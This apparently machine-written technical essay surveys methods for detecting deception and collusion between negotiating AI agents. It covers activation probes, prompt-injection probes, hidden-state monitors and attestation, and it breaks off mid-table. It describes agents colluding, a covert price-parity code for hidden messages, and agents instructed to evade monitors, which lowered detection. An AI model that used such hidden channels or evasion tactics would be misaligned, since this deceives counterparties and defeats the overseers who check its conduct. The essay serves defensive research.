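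Researchers could now measure the net effect, because Mohsin and Rahman have released the scores behind all their tables, which should include one for each agent. A researcher could pick one seat in each committee and set the threshold so that 1% of the 1,900 episodes without collusion raise an alarm from that seat. Counting the attempts caught when the seat held a colluder would give an estimate for the two-party case, and counting those caught from a random seat would test the coverage formula. The estimate would still describe committees in which all the agents run on the same model, so applying it to a buyer and a seller on different models would take new experiments.

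## What your agent's internals can say about the counterpart

The purchasing agent reads every message that the supplier's agent sends it. If it infers that the supplier is bluffing, a probe on its activations might detect that inference even if the agent never writes it down. The manufacturer would then have a kind of lie detector for an agent it can't inspect, but this can work only to the extent that the supplier's messages contain evidence of the bluff.

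### The information limit

Let S be the supplier's secret, such as whether it is bluffing. Let X be everything the purchasing agent has received, including its prompt, its documents, its tool results and the supplier's messages. Let H be its activations. Mohsin and Rahman write an agent's activations as a function of its context and its weights. The weights don't change during the negotiation, so the secret can affect H only through X. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

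I(S; H) ≤ I(S; X)

Here I(S; X) is the mutual information between S and X, which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. While processing the messages, the model can lose information about the secret or put that information in a more convenient form, but it can't create any.

Suppose half of all suppliers are bluffing about their lowest price. A bluffing supplier says "final offer" 80% of the time and an honest one 60% of the time, and their messages are otherwise alike. A reader's best strategy is to guess "bluffing" after seeing the phrase and "honest" otherwise. That guess is right for 80% of the bluffers and 40% of the honest suppliers, or 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60% overall. The best possible probe on the purchasing agent is also right 60% of the time, however large the model is.

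The probe would be nearly useless as an alarm. To keep false alarms at 1%, it could flag only one in 60 uses of the phrase, and it would catch about 1.3% of the bluffs.

More evidence raises the limit. If a supplier either always bluffs or never does, and chooses its words independently each time, the manufacturer can count how often the phrase appears over 25 orders. Guessing "bluffing" when the count is at least 18 is right about 87% of the time.

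This limit explains why results from probing the speaker don't apply to the listener. Hollinsworth and colleagues could tell a lying denial from an identical honest one because their probe read the activations of the model that wrote it. A listener that received the two denials in otherwise identical conversations would compute the same activations both times, so no probe on the listener could do better than guessing.

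The manufacturer can use this fact to check its rehearsals for leaks. It sends its agent identical supplier messages in two runs, changing only the stand-in's hidden stock figure. If a probe on the purchasing agent seems to distinguish the runs, something other than the messages has leaked the figure, perhaps an order number in the prompt.

### A better reading of the same messages

The limit is what a perfect reader could achieve, and real readers can do much worse. A probe may therefore find evidence that a judge missed, although a better judge could find it too.

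*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, gives some idea of how well one model's activations can expose another model's deception. The researchers replayed the records of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and applied probes to its activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. Detection was harder when concealment and equivocation were included, with 35.9% of cases caught at the 2% false alarm rate.

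The purchasing agent is probably in a worse position than GLM-4.7-Flash was. An agent's record normally includes its tool results, so a model reading the record can compare what the agent found with what it reported. The purchasing agent sees the supplier's claim about the last 2,000 pumps but not the stock record behind it.

*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) also studies the activations of a model reading replies it didn't write, and looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. A probe based on this direction could help if the supplier's agent gets a well-known engineering fact wrong, because the purchasing agent's model may have learned the correct one.

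A probe can also reveal evidence of messages that an auditor hasn't seen. Mohsin and Rahman's monitor has each agent's public messages and activations, but not the private channel or the system prompts. An outside auditor of the manufacturer might have similar access. If the supplier's agent proposed the split order in a side channel, the purchasing agent's activations could contain a trace of the proposal even though the public transcript doesn't. The manufacturer can read the side channel, so it gains nothing from the probe here.

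### Whether the supplier has redirected the agent

The information limit applies to the supplier's secrets, not to the purchasing agent's reactions, which the agent computes itself. Researchers have studied in particular detail how agents react to prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its owner's.

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's activations after it read the user's request, and again after it also read an outside document. They subtracted the first set from the second and trained a logistic regression on the difference. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, this classifier separated clean documents from those with planted instructions at an AUROC of at least 0.99. The planted tasks in its training data were all harmless, such as trivia questions,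 but it also detected malicious ones.

A commercial classifier that read only the text did almost as well as the probe, scoring 0.988 against 0.996 on one model. This is unsurprising, since the planted instruction is in the text. Abdelnabi and colleagues called the effect "task drift", but their related measure was about as high when the model ignored the planted task as when it carried it out. Like the published collusion probes, the method seems to detect that the model has read an instruction, not that it acted on it.

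Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a further problem when they ran six open models in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The usual test compares moments just after an agent has read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. A classifier given only seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the text, and none of the text itself, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

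They therefore compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in a run without the injection. They also replaced the attacker's request with either a harmless notice in the same formatting (a look-alike) or an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Then they trained a new probe with clean twins and look-alikes among its harmless examples. The table gives the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged at their default threshold.

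| Text the agent had just read | Usual probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Usual probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The third row matters most for the manufacturer, because suppliers routinely write things like "please confirm the delivery address by Thursday". The new probe still flagged a third of such instructions in familiar applications. It worked better with a stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. At that threshold, it caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82% in new ones.

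A simple word-count classifier trained on the same examples distinguished attacks from their matching clean versions at least as well as the new probe did. But at the strict threshold, the classifier caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications. The probe's advantage was that its threshold still worked in a new setting, which could be valuable to a manufacturer that keeps adding suppliers. However, Kale and Vishwanath didn't test attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it.

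Negotiation also makes it harder to define an injection. Kale and Vishwanath count as an injection any text that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. That would include a supplier's agent asking whether the manufacturer would take 2,500 pumps instead of 2,000, which is ordinary bargaining. The manufacturer needs to know whether its own agent is about to do something it shouldn't.

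Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, come closer to that by training one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model will follow it. They use attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it processes the text. Each layer has several attention heads, which each distribute their own weight. For each head, Qin and colleagues calculate

ρ = attention to the owner's instructions / (attention to the owner's instructions + attention to outside text)

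If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the manufacturer's instructions and 0.1 to the supplier's message, ρ is 0.75; reversing those weights makes it 0.25. The second probe is trained only on attacks, labelled by whether the model followed them.

In one test, Qwen3-8B was asked to classify the sentiment of texts that contained 500 attacks, and it resisted 322 of them. The first probe, which detects injections, rejected all 322. Rejecting a text only when both probes raised an alarm reduced these unnecessary rejections to about 40 and missed only 8 of the 178 successful attacks. With a different prompt, only 43 attacks succeeded, but the probes missed 9 of them.

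The two probes' weights were nearly at right angles, which suggests that the model represents noticing an instruction differently from following it. However, the tasks were short and had a clear right answer, whereas a purchasing agent may give in gradually over twenty messages.

### What the agent believes about the supplier

A probe may also reveal what the purchasing agent thinks the supplier knows or wants. Most of the evidence comes from false-belief stories, in which the reader knows something that a character doesn't, for example that someone moved an object while the character was away.

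*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that used such stories with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Linear probes on the attention heads indicated that the models represented the character's belief separately from their own. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, including on tasks the probes hadn't been trained on, so the models probably use these representations. Later work found that irrelevant changes in wording also shifted the representation of the character's belief, while that of the model's own belief stayed fairly stable. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads in a video model also captured a character's beliefs in simple scenes on a grid.

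These stories contain the facts needed to work out what the character believes. In a negotiation, the probe would read only the purchasing agent's guess about the supplier. If the supplier's agent has deceived the purchasing agent, an accurate probe will show the false belief. The manufacturer still learns from this that its agent believes the false claim.

The size of the change in belief shows how much the agent trusts the supplier. Abdulhai and colleagues model a naive listener as one who assumes that each stated fact is true with probability 1 − ε. In the earlier example, the agent's belief that stock is running out rises from 20% to 90%, which is a 36-fold increase in the odds, from 1:4 to 9:1. If one message caused the whole rise, then (1 − ε)/ε = 36 and ε = 1/37, so the agent is treating the supplier's word as about 97% reliable. If only 70% of the supplier's checkable claims have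 turned out to be true, the agent is too trusting.

Abdulhai and colleagues inferred the listener's beliefs by giving a separate language model the dialogue and the listener's private information. They did not use activations, but *CoSToM* (2026) describes a way to do so. One copy of a model reads a dialogue, and the researchers insert its activations into a second copy, which answers a question about what one of the speakers believes. An answer in words is easier to interpret than a probe score, but the second copy might produce a plausible guess that the first copy never made.

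To test whether a listener's activations reveal suspicion, researchers need conversations in which they know who lied. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) could supply them. In its benchmark, a customer-service agent has a business reason to deny customers something they are owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the agent a neutral question to confirm that it knows what the customer is owed, which helps separate lies from mistakes. The customer, another agent, never sees the service agent's private prompt. The benchmark has 64 cases in which the customer is owed something and 48 in which denial is correct.

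Researchers could run the customer on an open-weight model and test whether a probe on its activations can distinguish false denials from correct ones. They would have to remove the customer's tools for looking up the policy and the case record, because otherwise the probe might only reflect what the customer found there.

### Deception probes in a social game

Social games are another test because some players must deceive others who are trying to catch them. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the party game *Among Us*, in which five crewmates try to identify two impostors. They trained logistic regression probes on activations from layer 20 of 40 in Phi-4, using the last ten tokens of each example. A probe trained on contrasting honest and dishonest text from outside the game had an AUROC of 0.94 for lies in the game and 0.99 for deception, where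 both labels were based on another model's ratings.

Those probes were run on the player who was acting, not on the players who were listening. An impostor's input includes its role, while a crewmate has to infer who the impostors are from what it sees and hears. The deception labels closely followed the impostor role, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the probes might be detecting the role itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also found that such probes often fail when a model plays a character who says false things.

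Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can more easily interpret. One feature, labelled as contexts involving deception or questioning truthfulness, had an AUROC of 0.182 for identifying impostors, so it was usually stronger in crewmates. They suggest that it may respond to analysing deception instead of practising it. If so, it could be a crude measure of a listener's suspicion. But crewmates know from the rules that someone is lying, so a high value doesn't show that they suspect the right player.

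Game results give little reason to expect models to be good at detecting a counterpart's deception. Across 2,054 games with 18 models, reasoning models were much better than others at deceiving but no better at detecting deception. Those models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Nobody seems to have published the corresponding test on listeners, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso have released full logs of 400 games that could be used for it. A researcher could run Phi-4 on everything a crewmate had read before a vote and train a probe on its activations to identify the impostors. If the probe identified impostors more accurately than both the crewmates' votes and a strong judge given the same text, listener-side probes would look more promising.

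### When the activations can reveal more than the text

If the two agents share a secret, the purchasing agent could learn more from the supplier's messages than an outside reader could. Suppose both agents have the same list of random bits. To send "yes", the supplier's agent ends its price in an even number of cents if the next bit is 0 and an odd number if it is 1. To send "no", it does the reverse. Without the list, the last digit looks random, and an outside reader can do no better than guess. The purchasing agent can decode every message, and a probe on its activations might read the decoded answer.

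If K is the shared secret, the limit becomes

I(S; H) ≤ I(S; X, K)

If the list is in the agent's prompt or memory, it is already part of X and the manufacturer can look for it. Detection is harder if the secret is in the weights, perhaps because the same contractor fine-tuned both agents. The manufacturer could then read every word its agent received and not find the message, but the activations might contain it.

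The limit is also higher if the supplier's agent sends its hidden states instead of text, because those states become part of X and can contain much more about the supplier's secret than text would.

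## What partial access to the counterpart adds

If the supplier's agent sends only text, the manufacturer can learn no more about the supplier's secrets than that text and the manufacturer's own records contain. To learn more, it needs the supplier or one of the supplier's service providers to disclose something else. Suppliers have honest reasons to refuse, since an agent's prompt and reasoning may contain the lowest price the supplier would accept, but a large buyer could probably get some of the items below.

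| What the manufacturer gets | What it can do with it | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the words the supplier's agent wrote | See how sure the model was of each claim | The supplier or provider that reports the numbers |
| The agent's written reasoning, or a summary of it | Look for a plan or a motive | That the text is complete and reflects what drove the agent |
| The system prompt | Look for improper instructions | That the agent really ran on this prompt |
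| The model's weights without the prompt | Re-read the messages with the supplier's own model | That the agent really ran on these weights |
| A probe score from the model's provider | Combine it with the purchasing agent's score | The provider's probe, and its independence from its customer |
| Reports from a platform that hosts some of the agents | Learn about private channels on the platform | The platform, and that the agents don't talk elsewhere |

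The rows run roughly from least to most access, but more access isn't always more useful. If the supplier told its agent to invent a rival buyer, an evaluator could read that instruction in one line of the prompt but wouldn't find it in the weights.

### Token probabilities and written reasoning

Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the supplier's agent writes that 2,000 pumps are left, and the supplier discloses that the model gave this number a probability of 0.15. A model copying a number from a stock record normally gives it a probability close to 1, so the agent may well have made the number up. A probability of 0.99 wouldn't clear the agent, because a model instructed to write "2,000" would give it an equally high probability. The detector that used output probabilities in the earlier Gemma 2 9B tests had the same weakness.

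The manufacturer can't check the probabilities either, because it would need the model and everything the agent had read to recompute them. If it had those, it wouldn't need the supplier's figures.

An agent's written reasoning can directly reveal what it was trying to do. Storf and colleagues hid this reasoning from the judges in their main tests but let them read it in a separate comparison. Access helped when the agent mentioned its secret task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its tool calls. They don't report how much it helped. Access might help the manufacturer more than it helped the judges, because the manufacturer can't see most of the tool calls the supplier's agent makes.

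Storf and colleagues give three reasons not to depend on reasoning text. Training can make it hard to read, it doesn't always match what produced the answer, and future models may reason without writing anything readable. The supplier could also delete a sentence before it sends the text. A summary is riskier because its writer may have left out the sentence that mattered. Some providers show their customers only a summary, so the supplier may not have the full text to give.

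If the manufacturer has a choice, it should probably ask for the full reasoning from a few past negotiations that it picks at random, rather than summaries of all of them. If the agent wrote down an improper plan in one negotiation in ten, a random sample of 20 will include at least one such negotiation 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20).

### The system prompt

A simple program that uses word counts from prompts and private messages can detect some collusion. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Mohsin and Rahman's program caught 49% of collusion attempts on the committee task and 52% on code review, while their best activation probe caught 86% and 87%.

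These figures overstate how hard it is to read a prompt. The colluders receive a text labelled as a private briefing and a request to agree on how to steer the committee "without being noticed". Mohsin and Rahman point out that a careful reader would see this instruction.

The word counter probably did poorly because of the test's design. Each instruction comes in five wordings, and the word counter was always tested on one that was missing from its training data. It also had to tell colluders from decliners, whose prompts differ by a single sentence. In this benchmark, a 1% false-positive rate allows only 19 false alarms, so the word counter had to detect that sentence almost every time, which a person could do easily.

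Even a careful reading of the prompt shows only what somebody asked the agent to do. In the same benchmark, about 24% of the agents that were free to choose refused the instruction. If the supplier's prompt contained an improper line, the manufacturer would have good grounds for a complaint, but would still have to check the messages and the contract to find out whether the agent acted on it. A clean prompt doesn't show that the agent will behave properly, because the agent may have picked up an instruction later, from a document or another agent, or may have a goal trained into its weights.

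The manufacturer also needs some assurance that the supplier's agent ran on the prompt the manufacturer was shown. The supplier could send a hash of the prompt before the negotiation starts, and the prompt itself only if there is a dispute. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the prompt changes. With it, the manufacturer could check that the supplier didn't rewrite the prompt afterwards, but not that the agent used it.

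A stronger check is possible if the supplier says it uses an open-weight model. The manufacturer can run that model with the disclosed prompt and measure how improbable the agent's real replies are under it, as *API-TAIL* does for rented models. Disclosing the prompt removes the main obstacle to using that test here. If the supplier left a paragraph out of the disclosed prompt, the real replies might look more improbable than they would under the full prompt. *API-TAIL* wasn't tested for this purpose, so the manufacturer would have to determine how large an omission the test can detect.

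### Weights without the prompt

If the supplier discloses its model but not its prompt, the manufacturer can use the model as a stand-in for the supplier's agent. It can load the model, give it an ordinary prompt for a supplier's agent, feed it the messages from the negotiation, and apply a probe to its activations as if it had written the supplier's messages. If the manufacturer doesn't know which model the supplier uses, it can try the same thing with any model it has.

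Mohsin and Rahman ran a test that comes close to this. They took messages that colluders and decliners had already written, deleted the instruction and the private messages from the context, and scored the same messages again. Both kinds of agent now had the context an honest agent would have, and only their own replies differed. The table shows how well the probe separated colluders from decliners.

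| Model and task | AUROC with the full context | AUROC after the deletion | 95% interval after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, committee | 1.00 | 0.61 | Not given |
| Qwen3-14B, code review | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B, committee | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, committee | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Most of the separation came from text that the manufacturer wouldn't have. The rest must come from the public messages, because the model had no other input. A stand-in is therefore another way to analyze the transcript, though it may detect different things from a judge.

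Mohsin and Rahman don't say what these scores would mean for an alarm. For a rough idea, assume that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(2.33 − d), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUROC of 0.61 gives d ≈ 0.4 and a recall of about 3%. An AUROC of 0.80 gives a recall of about 12%.

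The choice of probe matters too. The decision probe fell only from 0.93 to 0.73 after the same deletion, and by the same calculation it would catch about 7%.

The comparison with a real stand-in is weak. In the test, the same weights wrote and re-read the messages. A manufacturer that has to guess the supplier's model wouldn't have this advantage, if it is one, and the test doesn't show how much would be lost. On the other hand, the probe had learned from contexts that included the instruction, so the shortened contexts were unlike anything in its training data. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge this, but they note that the decision probe kept much of its signal, so the deletion can't have removed everything. The manufacturer could avoid the problem by training its probe on re-read messages, which might work better, but Mohsin and Rahman don't report trying that.

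Access to the counterpart's weights helps more when its goal was trained into them. Probes could detect the goals that Mohsin and Rahman trained into adapters, but the researchers always took an agent's activations from the weights that had written its messages. To repeat this, the manufacturer would need the supplier's fine-tuned weights, not just the name of the original model. With only the original model, it would have to rely on reading the text, which worked less well in that experiment.

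If the supplier discloses the weights, the prompt and everything else its agent read, the manufacturer can recompute the activations after the deal, which effectively gives it white-box access. Small differences in the software probably wouldn't matter much, since Mohsin and Rahman generated the messages with one compressed version of each model and extracted the activations with another.

### A score computed by the provider

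If the supplier rents a closed model, only the provider can compute its activations. Rose and colleagues say that providers can do this, citing safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That doesn't show that any of them checks negotiations for collusion, let alone would send a score to its customer's trading partner. Their own framework is at an earlier stage, and they describe a version for pre-release evaluations as forthcoming. The manufacturer should treat a shared score as a proposal that it would have to negotiate.

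A score for the counterpart would be valuable. In the earlier example, honest agents' scores average 0, colluders' scores average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With only the purchasing agent's score, the manufacturer catches 75% of colluding pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. If it adds the supplier's agent's score to that one, the totals average 0 for honest pairs and 6 for colluding pairs, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is then 2.33 × 1.41, or about 3.3, and the manufacturer catches about 97% of colluding pairs.

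This assumes that the two scores are independent and on the same scale. Raw scores from two different models won't be on the same scale, so the provider should also report how often honest sessions on its model score that high.

Some published rules for combining scores would fail here. With two agents, Deception Split would subtract the lower score from the higher, so two colluders who both scored 3 would get a combined score of zero. Mohsin and Rahman's scans assume that at least one agent in the group is honest, which isn't true when both parties to a deal collude. Adding the two scores avoids both problems.

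A provider's score could also reveal an agent that deceives alone, which the purchasing agent's own score can't do. The provider would have to choose its layers for this purpose, since the ones Mohsin and Rahman used to detect collusion were meant to exclude lone deceivers.

The main weakness of collusion probes, that they detect the instruction to collude rather than the act, is partly an advantage here. Mohsin and Rahman argue that such a probe is most useful when the monitor can't see the instruction, and the manufacturer can't see the supplier's prompt. The probe's score would give the manufacturer a hint about that prompt without revealing the supplier's lowest price. The score could be unfair to the supplier, however, because Mohsin and Rahman's best probe also flagged many runs in which colluders never acted on the instruction. The manufacturer should therefore treat a high score as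 a reason to ask for the prompt, since it doesn't prove what the agent did.

The supplier pays the provider, so the provider has some reason not to embarrass the supplier. The supplier may also learn to keep its score low. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, recall at the original threshold fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, recall fell to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. A supplier that could see its own scores might evade the monitor better than those agents did, by trying many prompts and keeping the one that scored lowest.

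### Audits that keep the supplier's secrets

A third party can also inspect the supplier's agent and report only its conclusions. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI, but only after a serious attack and with OpenAI's consent. Few suppliers would agree to such an inspection for an order of pumps.

Hardware could do part of an auditor's job. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter, and they can sign a statement of which program ran there. This is called attestation. The two firms could use it as follows:

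1. They agree on a probe and on a program that applies it.
2. The supplier runs its agent and the program inside the protected area.
3. The processor signs a statement that contains the score and hashes of the program, the weights and the transcript.
4. The manufacturer checks the signature, and compares the transcript's hash with one it computes from its own copy.

The last step stops the supplier from submitting a cleaner conversation than the real one. The manufacturer learns the score but not the prompt.

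Processors of this kind are on sale, but using them to share a collusion score has only been proposed. Neither Rose and colleagues nor Mohsin and Rahman tested their probes in such a set-up. The manufacturer would still have to trust the chip's maker. The signature would show only that the agreed probe ran, so a probe that mistakes honest coordination for collusion would produce the same false alarms with or without the signature.

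### A platform that hosts some of the agents

A trading platform's operator can inspect private channels that other traders can't see. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies such an operator when the agents exchange hidden states instead of text, so a transcript wouldn't help. The sender's activations at its last token go directly into the receiver's input as a list of numbers.

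Their agents take part in a simulated auction in which a secret cartel tries to keep bids low. The researchers calculated in advance a list of numbers that makes the lowest bid more likely. They also told the receiving agent that a private signal was coming and that it should work out what the sender intended. Because the attack was staged in this way, it is only weak evidence of whether agents would develop such a code themselves. The researchers ran matched versions of the auction under six conditions to find out what the private signal contributes.

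| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Independent | No cartel and no private signal |
| Neutral signal | The private channel carries ordinary information |
| Text collusion | The cartel's intent appears in public text, and the hidden state is neutral |
| Hidden collusion | The prepared code goes through the private channel |
| Neutral replacement | A neutral signal from the same partner replaces the code |
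| Blocked signal | The cartel's goal remains, but nothing gets through |

Comparing cases of hidden collusion with cases where the signal is blocked separates the effect of the message from the effect of the goal. The manufacturer can't fully run this test on its supplier.

The monitor has three layers, none of which is trained on examples of collusion. The first measures how unusual a signal is compared with neutral ones. For each number in the sender's signal and the receiver's state, it calculates how many standard deviations the number is from its neutral average, then averages the squares of these distances. If three numbers were 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations away, the score would be (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7.

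The second layer asks whether the signal changed what the receiver did. Let p be the receiver's probabilities for each possible bid after the signal, and q the probabilities in a matched control, preferably one with the signal blocked. The score is

S₂ = max(0, average bid under q − average bid under p) + 5 × KL(p‖q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the only possible bids are 100 and 110. The receiver bids 100 with probability 0.2 without the signal and 0.7 with it. The average bid drops from 108 to 103, the divergence is about 0.58, and S₂ = 5 + 2.9 = 7.9.

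The third layer breaks the signal into features with a sparse autoencoder and counts those that are rare or absent in neutral signals. It is mainly meant to help people interpret an alarm. In the sequential version of the monitor, each layer contributes to the score only if the one before it has passed its threshold, so an odd signal with no harmful effect never gets a high score.

The sequential monitor had an average AUROC of 0.993 when both agents came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came from different ones. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters. Both averages count text collusion and hidden collusion together as bad cases, so they don't measure how well the monitor finds hidden signals alone. Kaur and colleagues tested hidden signals alone in auctions with 25 to 100 bidders and got AUROCs between 0.917 and 1.00, but the smallest of those settings had only two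 scheduled exchanges to test. The second layer also needs its matched control when it scores a signal, so somebody has to be able to rerun the receiver.

The manufacturer might be able to use this method without a platform. If its agent receives the hidden state, the manufacturer already has the incoming signal and its agent's state, and it can rerun the agent with the signal removed. It would still need examples of honest signals. If the two agents ran on different models, someone would also have to train an adapter between their activations, using honest examples from both. Kaur and colleagues didn't test this one-sided version.

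They did test a platform with mixed permissions, but only on stopping the cartel. If the platform had white-box access to a sender, it reran that sender under a neutral prompt and used the resulting bid and signal. It gave receivers it had white-box access to a neutral signal in place of the suspect one. For the remaining cartel members, it added an instruction to act independently. The table shows the results, averaged over eight auction settings with one random seed each. A low bid is one no more than 5 credits above the starting price. Recovery is the share of the gap between the receivers' collusive and neutral bidding that the platform closed.

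| Share of cartel members with white-box access | Change in low bids (percentage points) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.0 | 12.4% |
| 25% | −16.2 | 34.7% |
| 50% | −28.3 | 70.1% |
| 75% | −39.0 | 93.0% |
| 100% | −47.3 | 100% |

The last row is 100% by construction, because the platform replaced the collusive decisions with the same neutral reruns that define full recovery. Kaur and colleagues call it a sanity check. The rows for partial access depend on the same replacement, so they show the benefit of having an exact neutral copy for more of the agents, which a real platform would rarely have.

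None of these rows measures detection. The platform already knew which agents belonged to the cartel, and Kaur and colleagues didn't test the monitor with some of the agents hidden from it. Their "black-box" agents also accept new instructions from the platform, which is more control than the manufacturer has over the supplier's agent. That control achieved little by itself. In the first row, instructing every agent in the auction cut low bids by 29.5 points, but recovery was only 2.9%, so the agents stopped bidding low without returning to their normal bidding.

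The middle rows suggest that controlling one end of a private channel may be enough to cut it, which is relevant to the one-sided case. Cartel members exchange signals in pairs, and the platform can neutralise a signal from either end. If it has white-box access to a random share f of the members, it controls at least one end of about 1 − (1 − f)² of the pairs, which is 44%, 75% and 94% for the three middle rows. The measured recovery is fairly close to that, at 35%, 70% and 93%. The manufacturer always controls one end of any channel to its own agent, so it can refuse hidden states and accept only text, whatever the supplier discloses.

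## Comparing methods and setting an alarm

The manufacturer may have several ways to check a negotiation: a judge that reads the transcript, a probe on its own agent, and perhaps a prompt or a score that the supplier discloses. The published figures don't show which works best, because researchers tested the methods on different conversations, with different honest agents and different levels of access. A fair comparison would test every method on the same negotiations.

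The manufacturer can compare methods in rehearsals, where it plays both sides. It records everything about both agents, then hides some of the records from each method. The judge gets only the transcript. A one-sided method also gets the purchasing agent's prompt, reasoning and activations. A partial-access method gets all of that plus whatever the supplier might disclose. Every method scores the negotiation at the same point, and the manufacturer sets each threshold so that 1% of the same set of honest negotiations raise an alarm.

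The manufacturer should then compare the methods case by case. Suppose the judge catches 50 of 200 rigged rehearsals and the one-sided probe catches 80, with 40 in common. The probe caught 40 that the judge missed, and the judge caught 10 that the probe missed. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The judge is still useful, since together they caught 90. But if each alarm has a 1% false-alarm rate, up to 2% of honest negotiations will set off at least one of them, so the manufacturer would have to tighten both thresholds, and the pair might then catch fewer than 90.

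### Scores taken after the outcome

A detector can score well because its input contains the answer, which Mohsin and Rahman call outcome leakage. In their benchmark, a collusion attempt succeeds when every colluder votes for the option they were meant to push. Every successful attempt therefore contains such a vote, and honest episodes rarely do. A rule that only checks whether an episode contains a vote for that option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

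The leak also raises the scores of better detectors. Both language-model judges scored 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it. The size of the leak depends on the task. In code review, honest reviewers sometimes approve a flawed change, so the vote rule caught only 15% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, although its AUROC was still 0.98.

Mohsin and Rahman say that Rose and colleagues' committee test has the same leak. This is hard to confirm because, according to one appendix of the committee paper, the activations come from the three discussion rounds, but according to another, they were measured in the final phase, when agents submit their votes. Either way, Rose and colleagues kept only the runs in which both colluders voted as instructed, so their perfect committee scores don't cover failed attempts.

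In the pump negotiation, the signed contract corresponds to the vote. A detector that reads two $40,000 orders will identify a split order every time. This helps the manufacturer find the breach, but it doesn't show that the detector could have warned anyone beforehand. To test whether it could, the manufacturer should save each score before its agent accepts a quote. The manufacturer should also count the rehearsals in which the two agents tried to split the order and failed.

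### Nine checks on a detector

Scoring before the outcome is one of nine checks that Mohsin and Rahman recommend for any collusion detector. The manufacturer can run most of these checks with one instrumented agent, though usually in rehearsals, where the manufacturer knows what each agent was told.

| Check | Fault that it exposes | Possible with one instrumented agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the outcome, and include failed attempts | The detector reads the result | Yes |
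| Include agents that received the instruction and declined | The detector reacts to receiving the instruction | Yes, for the purchasing agent |
| Delete the instruction and score the same messages again | The detector reads the instruction or the note about declining | Yes, for the purchasing agent |
| Compare agents that had the same prompt and decided differently | The detector reads the prompt, not the choice | Yes, if the agent sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses |
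| Try a classifier that sees only features such as length and speaking order | The task is solvable without the model | Yes, from the transcript |
| Build the best possible reader of the public record | The transcript holds too little evidence for a fair comparison with text monitors | Yes, in rehearsals |
| Train the goal into the weights and remove the instruction | The detector works only on instructed agents | Yes, if the firm can fine-tune its own model |
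| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with intervals | A good AUROC hides a useless alarm | Partly: real deals can supply the false-alarm rate, but recall needs rehearsals |
| Set the threshold on new wordings and new tasks | The stated false-alarm rate doesn't hold | Partly: the firm can't foresee how the supplier's agent will change |

The checks share the principle that a detector separating two groups of agents may be using any difference between them. An evaluator can credit the result to the agent's decision only if the groups differ only in that decision and in what the agents write as a consequence. No single check achieves this. For instance, decliners have an extra sentence in their prompts, and deleting an instruction leaves the model with a context unlike its training examples. Mohsin and Rahman therefore draw conclusions only where several checks agree.

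Testing on unfamiliar scenarios matters even for a weak detector. The LessWrong post *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* describes a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.66, which fell to between 0.55 and 0.60 on scenarios left out of its training. A manufacturer that runs a small model may not get the results reported for larger ones.

### Probes against text monitors

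Mohsin and Rahman's committee episodes allow the most direct comparison, because every detector was tested on the same 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 other episodes before the vote.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance reader | Public positions | 0.68 | 5% |
| Published probe recipe | Every agent's activations | 0.78 | 6% |
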